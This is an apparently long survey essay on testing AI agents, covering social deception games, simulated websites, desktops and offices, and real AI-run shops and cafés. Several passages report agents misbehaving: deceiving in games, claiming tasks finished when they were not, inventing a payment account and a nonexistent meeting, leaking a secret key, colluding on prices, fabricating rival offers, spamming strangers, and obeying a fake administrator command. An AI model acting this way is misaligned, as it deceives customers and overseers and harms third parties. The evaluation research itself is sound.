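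*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten small or older models on 22 social games, six of which had hidden roles. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last overall but first in three games, including one about bribing an inspector. When playing a villager in *Werewolf*, GPT-5 mini cast 77% of its daytime votes for a werewolf, compared with 43% for random voting and 16% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Models also gave away secrets. In *Chameleon*, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word and has to show that they know it without revealing it. GPT-5 mini never gave the word as its clue but named it in the later discussion in 70% of games. The prompt did not warn players that the chameleon would read the discussion, so the leaks were partly a failure to think through the rules.

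*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the game *Among Us*, cites earlier findings that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. But He and colleagues did not find this to be a general rule. Some models were better at hiding and others at seeking, even in the same game.

*Beyond Survival* (2025) also scores models on how closely their statements and decisions match those of people in televised *Werewolf* games, and finds that leading models fall short. This scoring rewards human-like play, which is not always the best play. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had more recent models play *Blood on the Clocktower*, in which every role has a special power and the evil team knows its own members. He reports that the evil players coordinated elaborate schemes to deceive the others, and that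 their opponents successfully reasoned together against them, but that the models were limited in long-term strategy.

### Conversations with private goals

Most social situations have no winner. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a character and a private goal, and had raters score the conversation. In one of the 90 scenarios, the seller of a chair hopes to get $90 and the buyer hopes to pay $80. The 40 characters have personalities, jobs and secrets, and a conversation lasts up to 20 turns. The table lists the seven scoring dimensions. Its last two columns give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and those of human raters, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

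| Dimension | Range | Question for the rater | Correlation when a model plays | Correlation when a person plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | Did the character achieve its goal? | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Was it natural and in character? | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did it learn something new and important? | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Did the relationship improve or suffer? | 0.56 | 0.49 |
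| Money | −5 to 5 | Did it gain or lose materially? | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did it reveal what it wanted to hide? | 0.22 | – |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did it break norms or laws? | 0.33 | 0.42 |

On the 20 hardest tasks, people scored 5.95 for achieving their goals in conversations with GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored 4.85 in conversations with people. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, while people used 16.8. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly that amount, while people started at $400. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

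### Tabletop role-playing and story games

In *Dungeons and Dragons*, a game master describes a scene, the players say what their characters do, and dice settle uncertain actions. A campaign can last for months, and players have to stay in character, keep track of the story and improvise when someone does something unexpected. Callison-Burch and colleagues (2022) collected nearly 900 games that people played in writing, and asked a language model to write the next turn or infer facts about the characters. This measures how well a model continues human play, but doesn't test how it handles the consequences of its own choices. Later experiments had models play out fights, with software to enforce the rules. These experiments test tactics and record-keeping, which are easier to score than the improvisation that makes a good session.

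Story games with set choices are easier to grade. MACHIAVELLI, by Pan and colleagues (2023), consists of 134 text adventures in which the agent picks from a list of actions and earns points for achievements. GPT-4 labelled more than half a million scenes for harms such as deception, injury and the pursuit of power. Each agent gets one score for success and another for harm, and the researchers compare both with random play. They found some tension between succeeding and avoiding harm, although instructions to behave morally reduced harm. However, an agent that chooses harmful actions may be following the conventions of the genre, like a reader who makes a character steal in a crime story.

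### Cooperation with strangers

The Concordia contest used a program as the game master, a role borrowed from tabletop games. The program describes each situation in text and determines what happens when characters act. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, for which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the software around it.

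The situations included friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling and workers deciding whether to strike. In visitor mode, the agent joins a group of unfamiliar players and has to fit in with their way of cooperating. In resident mode, copies of the agent form the majority and a few strangers join them, which tests whether the group can keep cooperating without letting the newcomers exploit it.

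On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline, and scores were lower when a task required persuading others or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported much better results on the practice scenarios, so their agents had probably adapted to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text, which makes it hard to tell poor cooperation from a weak model.

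### Model judges

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores correlated reasonably well with human ratings of whether a character achieved its goal, but poorly with ratings of whether it kept a secret. GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores than people did. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so not all of the disagreement was due to GPT-4.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) found a more specific error in a model judge's ratings of ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People marked an agent down if its decision contradicted the beliefs it was supposed to hold, but the model judge often rated the same decision as consistent because it was within the rules.

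Model judges do much better when there is a clear result. He and colleagues had a judge apply the *Sotopia* criteria to their games, and its scores agreed with the actual outcome in 92.5% of comparisons between players. This suggests that model judges are more reliable at identifying who won than at assessing how players behaved, though assessing behaviour is often the reason for using them.

Readers can also overestimate how well researchers have checked a judge. Duffy and colleagues tested theirs by running GPT-4o at three settings, and the results agreed on 84% of 50 messages. This shows the judge is fairly consistent, but not that people would agree with it.

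### Agreeable partners

Language models can be easier to negotiate with than people. When two *Sotopia* characters had to agree on what music to play, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise, while people held out for what they wanted. Some models are also more agreeable than others. In a bargaining game that He and colleagues ran, GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of them. An agent that has only negotiated with agreeable models may be unprepared for hard bargaining. Tests of service work that use a model to play the customer may likewise be easier than dealing with real customers.

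Models can also fall for tricks that would not fool most people. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a *Diplomacy* player tried to win over hostile opponents, all copies of Mistral-Small. A fake administrator command improved relations more than twice as much as the best ordinary method of persuasion.

In a 2026 experiment, 605 people played *So Long Sucker*, a 1950 game that cannot be won without betrayal, against AI opponents. Gemini had won 70% of the more complex games against other models, partly by inventing fake institutions. The people won 88.4% of their games. They were probably not a random sample of the public, but the result suggests that how well a model deceives other models does not reliably predict how well it deceives people.

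### Ratings and the pool of opponents

Suppose agent X lies boldly and agent Y plays cautiously. X beats trusting opponents 90% of the time and wary ones 20%, while Y beats trusting opponents 70% of the time and wary ones 60%. If every opponent is rated 1,000, the chess rating formula gives an agent with an average win rate of *p* a rating of 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Opponents | X's win rate | X's rating | Y's win rate | Y's rating |
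|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trusting, one wary | 83% | 1,275 | 69% | 1,139 |
| Five trusting, five wary | 55% | 1,035 | 65% | 1,108 |

X loses 240 points and first place without playing any differently.

GPT-5 mini's rank also differed between two studies. It finished last of eight in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' *Werewolf* games, where its opponents included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It was one of the top two in He and colleagues' tournament, where most of the other models were small. The games also differed, so the opponents may not explain the whole change.

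A weak player usually raises its opponents' scores but can lower its partners' scores. In one *Sotopia* scenario, two characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. GPT-4 failed because its partner, Llama 2, kept ignoring its questions.

### Playing a part

Winning as a werewolf shows that a model can deceive, because the other players were trying to catch it and the rules determined the result. But since the game requires lying, a win isn't evidence that the model would lie to a user.

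Behaviour that comes directly from the prompt is weaker evidence. If researchers tell a model to play a harsh prison guard and it is harsh, this shows only that it can play the part. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which antisocial behaviour emerged from the combination of assigned roles and setting. To find out whether such behaviour reflects the model itself, researchers would need to change the role and see which behaviour persists. In *Diplomacy*, much of the aggression depended on the prompt. Mistral-Small left 59% of its units in place under one set of instructions and 24% under another that told it its units were conquistadors.

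A weak score in a role is also ambiguous. GPT-5 mini was the best of ten models at keeping spies out of the team in the game *Resistance*, but only average as a spy. It may be bad at deception, or its training may have discouraged lying even in a game.

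## Experiments on copies of websites, desktops and offices

To test an agent that handles refunds, researchers need a computer system as well as a customer for it to talk to, because the agent must issue refunds and not only promise them. They cannot let an untested agent practise on a real shop's orders, so they build a copy of the shop with invented customers and payments, and reset it after each attempt.

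### How a copied system works

Live websites are hard to use for fair comparisons. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that live sites' content and settings change without warning, and that many sites use CAPTCHA puzzles to block bots. They therefore built a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system from open-source software, and filled them with data from real sites. A script resets all four, so every agent starts from the same state.

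*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a whole desktop. The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. A snapshot stores the machine's complete state, so the machine can be restored if the agent deletes the wrong folder. Many tasks start partway through some work, with files already open, because people often want help at that point.

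One WebArena task has the instruction: Post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". At each step, the agent receives the page's address and its content, either as a picture or as a text outline in which every button and link has a number. To press a button, it writes a command such as "click" followed by the number. A successful run might go like this:

1. A script resets the forum.
2. The agent opens the list of forums and clicks on the one for New York.
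3. It clicks on the button for a new post.
4. It types a title and the question, and submits them.
5. It reports that it has finished.
6. A grading program finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC".

Because the grading is state-based, an agent that found the forum through the search box would also pass, and one that only claimed to have posted the question would fail. An agent that asked whether people need cars in New York City would wrongly fail too, a small example of the grading faults that affect these benchmarks. Tasks that only require finding information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, leave nothing in the database to check, so the program compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

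A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, and the agent should say so. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without this instruction, its overall success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 78% to 44%.

### From single buttons to whole desktops

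This method grew out of OpenAI's Universe, which included recorded websites and short browser tasks. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented both as a platform for research on web agents. The collection of short tasks, MiniWoB, grew from 80 tasks to 125 in a later version, MiniWoB++. By 2019, an agent described in *Learning to Navigate the Web* succeeded 100% of the time on several of the difficult tasks without copying human examples. MiniWoB tests whether an agent can read and operate a web page, but each task involves only one simple page.

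WebArena's 812 tasks require an agent to navigate whole sites and sometimes to use several together. One task is to look up Pittsburgh's art museums in a copy of Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and add the route to a file on the code-hosting site.

OSWorld has 369 tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, the Chrome browser and the image editor GIMP, and 101 of them involve more than one program. When it launched, agents often clicked in the wrong place, repeated themselves or got stuck when an unexpected window appeared. The best score was 12.2%, from GPT-4 using a text description of the screen. No agent given only screenshots scored above 5.8%.

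Those early agents also performed unevenly across types of task. With screenshots and text, GPT-4o completed 42% of operating system tasks but only 6% of office software tasks. People completed between 70% and 75% of the tasks in every category.

### Colleagues and customers

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company, with 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance and other office work. The agent has its own computer and access to the company's code, files, project plans and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the agent's colleagues, using the software behind *Sotopia*. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. The partial score for a task is 1 if the agent earns every point and otherwise half the share of points earned, so three points out of four gives 0.375.

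The agents made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. One asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another could not find the right person in the chat program, so it renamed a different user.

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent handles customer service for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It talks to a customer played by GPT-4, and it looks things up and changes orders by calling functions rather than using a screen. It has to follow a written policy and can't see the instructions given to GPT-4. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to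 hear both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This check is quick and objective but does not cover the whole policy. For example, the agent should ask the customer to confirm before making a return, but it can pass without asking.

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy to test whether agents used it. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of those it could do. On the airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on cabin and membership level, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's airline score barely changed, probably because it could not follow such complicated rules even when it had them.

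### Scores at launch and since

The table shows the share of tasks the best agent completed. The later WebArena score comes from Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, and the later OSWorld score comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Those for τ-bench come from AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) and Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

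| Benchmark | Tasks | People | Best at launch | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 78.2% | 14.4% (GPT-4) | 71.6% (OpAgent, listed in October 2026) |
| OSWorld | 369 | 72.4% | 12.2% (GPT-4) | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent, August 2026) |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | – | 24.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |
| τ-bench, shop | 115 | – | 61.2% (GPT-4o) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, listed in August 2026) |
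| τ-bench, airline | 50 | – | 35.2% (GPT-4o) | 83.1%, on the 26 tasks without known faults |

The later OSWorld score is for OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision that fixed more than 300 faults, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Some of the rise since launch may come from better tasks and grading. TheAgentCompany's low score mainly reflects its age. OpenTrain AI's *TheAgentCompany* found in May 2026 that the benchmark's public results had not changed since November 2025, so the table is weak evidence of how current agents would do on it.

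Agents now score well above the human result of 72.4% on OSWorld, but the human testers were computer science students who had never used the software. Experienced office workers would probably do better. WebArena's human score comes from five graduate students who attempted 170 of the tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the instructions or leaving part of the task unfinished.

OSWorld-Verified also seems close to saturation. Four Claude models scored between 83.4% and 85.4%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the companies' own documents. The telecom test added in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, seems close to saturation too. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

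### Eight successes in a row

An average score does not show whether an agent can do the same job every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Yao and colleagues call this measure pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

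C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. For example, an agent that succeeds in four of five trials has a pass^2 of 6/10, because both trials succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt, but a customer does not get three refunds to choose from.

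GPT-4o averaged about 61% in the τ-bench shop, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2% (0.612⁸). That calculation exaggerates how quickly reliability falls because the agent could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

An agent that always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails at a tenth kind has an average of 90% and a pass^8 of 90%. A company can send the tenth kind to its staff. If the agent instead fails at random on 10% of requests, the company can't know in advance which ones need a person.

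Newer models have the same problem on harder tests. The table shows results from *E-Bench* (2026), where agents must make exact changes to data in software products, and from the *Dev Set Leaderboard* of CAR-bench, which tests in-car assistants.

| Test | Model | Average for one attempt | Three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| E-Bench | GPT-5.5 | Over 66% | 57.6% |
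| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% |

On E-Bench, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 87.6% of the tasks. It succeeded every time on about 59% of the tasks and only sometimes on about 29%. On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead on single attempts but clearly behind when all three attempts have to succeed.

Repeating a task under identical conditions measures only one kind of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that τ-bench leaves out changes to the input and faults in the agent's tools. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* adds both. One agent, which averaged 59.2%, lost no accuracy when tools failed. When the researchers reworded the prompts, however, its robustness score fell to 0.84, where 1 means no loss. The most accurate agent scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on all the disturbances. At least in this small set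 of tasks, the best agents coped well with such changes.

### What the copies leave out

A copied system makes comparisons fair partly by removing what makes the real internet difficult. Its pages stay the same between runs. Researchers have set up the accounts, so an agent rarely has to get past a security check. The pages contain no instructions planted by strangers to hijack the agent, and companies such as Anthropic test for such attacks separately. Resetting the system also undoes every mistake. Tests on the live web restore some of these difficulties but are harder to repeat.

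| Benchmark | Main abilities it tests | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | Reading and operating a page | Finding a way through a whole site |
| WebArena | Navigating sites, recovering from wrong turns, knowing when to stop | Changing pages, security checks |
| OSWorld | Precise use of a mouse, coordinating programs | Long projects, unclear requests |
| TheAgentCompany | Coordinating programs and asking colleagues | Vague goals, creative work |
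| τ-bench | Following rules, getting information from a customer | Reading a screen, suspicious or dishonest customers |

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, fills several of these gaps. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent claims travel expenses through an old-fashioned company portal. It reads a guide to the portal, finds the receipts in an email account and the charges in a bank account, and takes personal details from an earlier claim. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should submit. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by a model that is given only certain facts.

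Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. Its score with partial credit was 54.8%, so it often did much of the work but missed something. In the comparison by task length, no model completed any of the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes. Agents forgot constraints, missed new messages and guessed instead of asking. They spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

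*OSWorld 2.0* also checks some tasks for side effects that a check of the requested result alone would miss. One agent uploaded a project but published a secret access key with it. Another found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

Scores on these tests have also risen quickly. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of tasks, with a partial score of 77.9%, although Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for this run. GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work offline, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Even if Anthropic's changes explain part of the improvement, agents are clearly much better at long office tasks than they were in June.

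### Familiar software and general ability

High scores on these benchmarks could reflect a general ability to use computers or heavy training on similar systems, which is common. OpenEnv's *BrowserGym Environment Server* offers MiniWoB++, formerly a test, for training, and more realistic sites for testing. *WebGym* (2026) describes a much larger training environment for web agents. OpAgent, which has the highest WebArena score in the table, includes a model with extra training in locating things on the screen. Language models have probably also been trained on manuals and help forums for the programs in WebArena and OSWorld, because those programs are popular.

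In TheAgentCompany, agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks, many of which a person would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because model developers focus on programming and can train on public programming material, while companies keep their administrative records private. They did not test this explanation. The administrative tasks also involved more conversation and more awkward office software, which may have contributed to the gap.

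An agent can also complete one version of a task and fail another within a familiar program. Zhou and colleagues created several versions of most WebArena tasks, such as copying one code project or copying all the projects of a particular company. GPT-4 completed every version in only four of 61 groups of related tasks. Some versions were harder than others, but an agent that could apply the same method across versions should have completed more of them.

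*WebArena-Pro* comes closer to testing agents on unfamiliar software. Its 300 tasks cover 20 web applications, with a wider range of layouts and workflows than the original WebArena. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 37.0%. Wizwand's *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)* lists the same model at 53.8% on WebArena. The drop is consistent with agents depending on familiar kinds of site, but the new tasks also include audio and video, and the two harnesses may differ, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

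Other results point towards a more general skill. In τ-bench, even an older model, GPT-4o, could follow some arbitrary airline rules that it had just read. *OSWorld 2.0* has 22 tasks in which the agent must learn a procedure from a guide, as with the expenses portal. Agents had less trouble with this than with information that nobody had given them directly or that changed during the task.

Agents' Last Exam, which Snorkel AI helped to fund, covers long professional tasks in 55 branches of industry. Specialist work like this is a broader test, but the cause of a failure can be unclear, since the agent might not know the program or might not know the profession.

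The most likely explanation is that training on common software gives agents a large head start, which they combine with a real but less reliable ability to learn new procedures. People have a head start too, since someone who knows Microsoft Excel will find much of LibreOffice familiar. To separate the head start from the ability to learn, researchers could give agents the same accounting task in a well-known program and in a newly written one with different menus and terms, then repeat it to see how quickly they improve. GPT-6 Astra's success on *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the best models would learn something from such practice, but an accounting program has far more functions than an *ARC-AGI-3* game, and a wrong entry may go unnoticed until the end of the year.

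## Observations on the live internet and in real businesses

Agents tested on the live internet can do things that researchers cannot undo, such as emailing a real person, whereas a simulated office can be reset. Some tests limit this problem by only having agents look things up. Others give agents accounts, money and contact with strangers, and record what happens.

### Fixed answers on a changing web

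*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people. In an easy one, the agent has to find how many patients took part in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. A hard one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which of them spent the least time in space, leaving out those who never flew. A program checks the answer, "White; 5876", which gives the astronaut's surname and his minutes in space.

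People answered 92% of the questions correctly and took 6 to 17 minutes on each. GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly, and none of the hardest ones. By October 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on 165 of the questions, using Claude Opus 4. It answered one more question correctly than an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but cost over five times as much. Both models are now several generations old. The answers to these 165 questions are public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

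OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, could not answer them. When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, people had given up on about 70% of the questions after two hours, while the finished version of Deep Research answered about half. A high score on BrowseComp therefore shows unusual persistence in searching, rather than the closer-to-ordinary competence that GAIA tests.

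Online-Mind2Web tests agents on tasks on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), most agents completed about 30% of the tasks. They often missed conditions about numbers or dates, relied too much on keyword search and explored too little. People judged the results, and the researchers also built an automatic judge that uses key screenshots from each attempt and agreed with people more often than earlier automatic judges did.

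Changes to the web make all these scores hard to repeat. Mialon and colleagues tied some questions to a date, such as what Wikipedia stated in 2020. This fixes the answer, but the page that contains it can still move or disappear. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's tasks become impossible each month. After a year, 78% would still work (0.98¹²), so a perfect agent would score lower than one that got 80% at launch. Researchers can replace the broken tasks, but then the old and new scores come from different tests. A test can also become easier if someone posts the answers online, because an agent with a search engine may find them.

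GAIA only requires agents to read and click. Mialon and colleagues left out posting comments and booking meetings because they saw no easy way to test these actions on real sites without spamming them. Agents that run a business have to take such actions.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in businesses, has run vending machines both in simulation and in real offices. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original simulation, in which an agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it could not work out how to stock the machine and searched for a support team that did not exist. It then announced by email that the business had closed. When the machine's fees continued, the agent sent another email with the subject "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized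 Fees After Business Termination".

In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The run ends if the agent goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay. Sales depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has to rely on notes and reminders.

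By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The gap between the two Claude models is much smaller than the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than observing people play, so it shows room for improvement but not how well people would do.

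*AutoVend* (2026) describes a related simulation in which an agent manages a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules.

Andon Labs sees Vending-Bench partly as a test of generality, because it shows whether models trained heavily in programming can also run a business. In the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said his team was surprised that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. He linked the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the score depends considerably on training in business, and less on an ability that carries over from programming. But nobody has tested his explanation, and Opus 4.8 also differed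 from Opus 4.7 in other ways.

### Claude's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first real counterpart to simulated businesses, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, all Anthropic employees, over Slack. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs restocked it for an hourly fee and secretly played the wholesaler, so the experiment was still partly a simulation.

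The shop lost money. Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch chocolate milk, and refused to order harmful items. But it passed up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into many discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

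The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claude described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which security staff explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

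The second phase went much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. According to Anthropic's report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), newer models took over, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

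Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and employees grew tired of asking for discounts.

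Customers could still trick the agents. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claude also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage and, after a dubious vote on the chief executive's name, announced that an employee had become the real chief executive. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, whom Anthropic let test the system, persuaded it to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

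### A café and a store

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company had installed seven vending machines in offices by that month. It later decided that vending machines were too easy and moved on to businesses with human staff. In April 2026, it put Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, where people made the food and served customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Gemini arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, and advertised for staff. After about a month, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but Gemini also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Gemini forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context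 window.

A Claude-based agent called Luna runs a store in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money fast (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

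### What the simulation predicted

The original Vending-Bench came out before Claude opened its shop, so its results can serve as a prediction.

| Problem in a real business | What the simulation had shown |
|---|---|
| Claude loses touch with reality | Similar breakdowns, such as closing a business that was still running |
| Agents forget orders and policies | Long runs test this directly |
| Customers talk the agent into discounts | Missed, because simulated customers just bought or didn't buy |
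| Illegal contracts, a false election, hiring below minimum wage | Missed, because nothing like this could happen |

The simulation correctly predicted the general risk that an agent would stop behaving coherently over a long run, but not the form this would take. It also did not predict that Claude's tendency to please the people it dealt with would cause much of the damage in the real shop. Andon Labs used this experience to improve the simulation, adding dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds in version 2. The new version's resemblance to the real shops is therefore no longer independent evidence that simulations predict reality.

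The simulation has also led to misconduct that agents had little opportunity for in the office shop. In a version with several competing machines, agents agreed to fix prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Petersson also described an agent that made up a lower offer from a rival supplier while bargaining. These incidents may be warnings about real markets, but they are hard to interpret. In another of Petersson's examples, Claude Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and could not suffer, so it might have treated a real customer better.

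### Fifteen businesses with real money

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, has agents invent businesses and run them on the real internet. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The agents could advertise but not contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

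| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first because it spent the least on advertising, although it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three by losing nothing, much as doing nothing won at *Tennis* in the Atari experiments. Over three days, profit mostly penalises start-up costs, though it is the right measure for an owner. Claude's sales, mainly of permit reports for builders and programmes for funerals, are better evidence of business ability, although half of its total loss came from the funeral business.

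GPT-6 Astra also leads the simulated leaderboard, so the simulation seems to have predicted the winner, though the two results were achieved differently. Astra traded successfully for a year in the simulation, and its successor won the real contest without selling anything.

The rule against contacting strangers probably mattered a lot. In another company's experiment, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and instructions to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers in 72 hours, and some spammed or invoiced strangers.

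### AI Village

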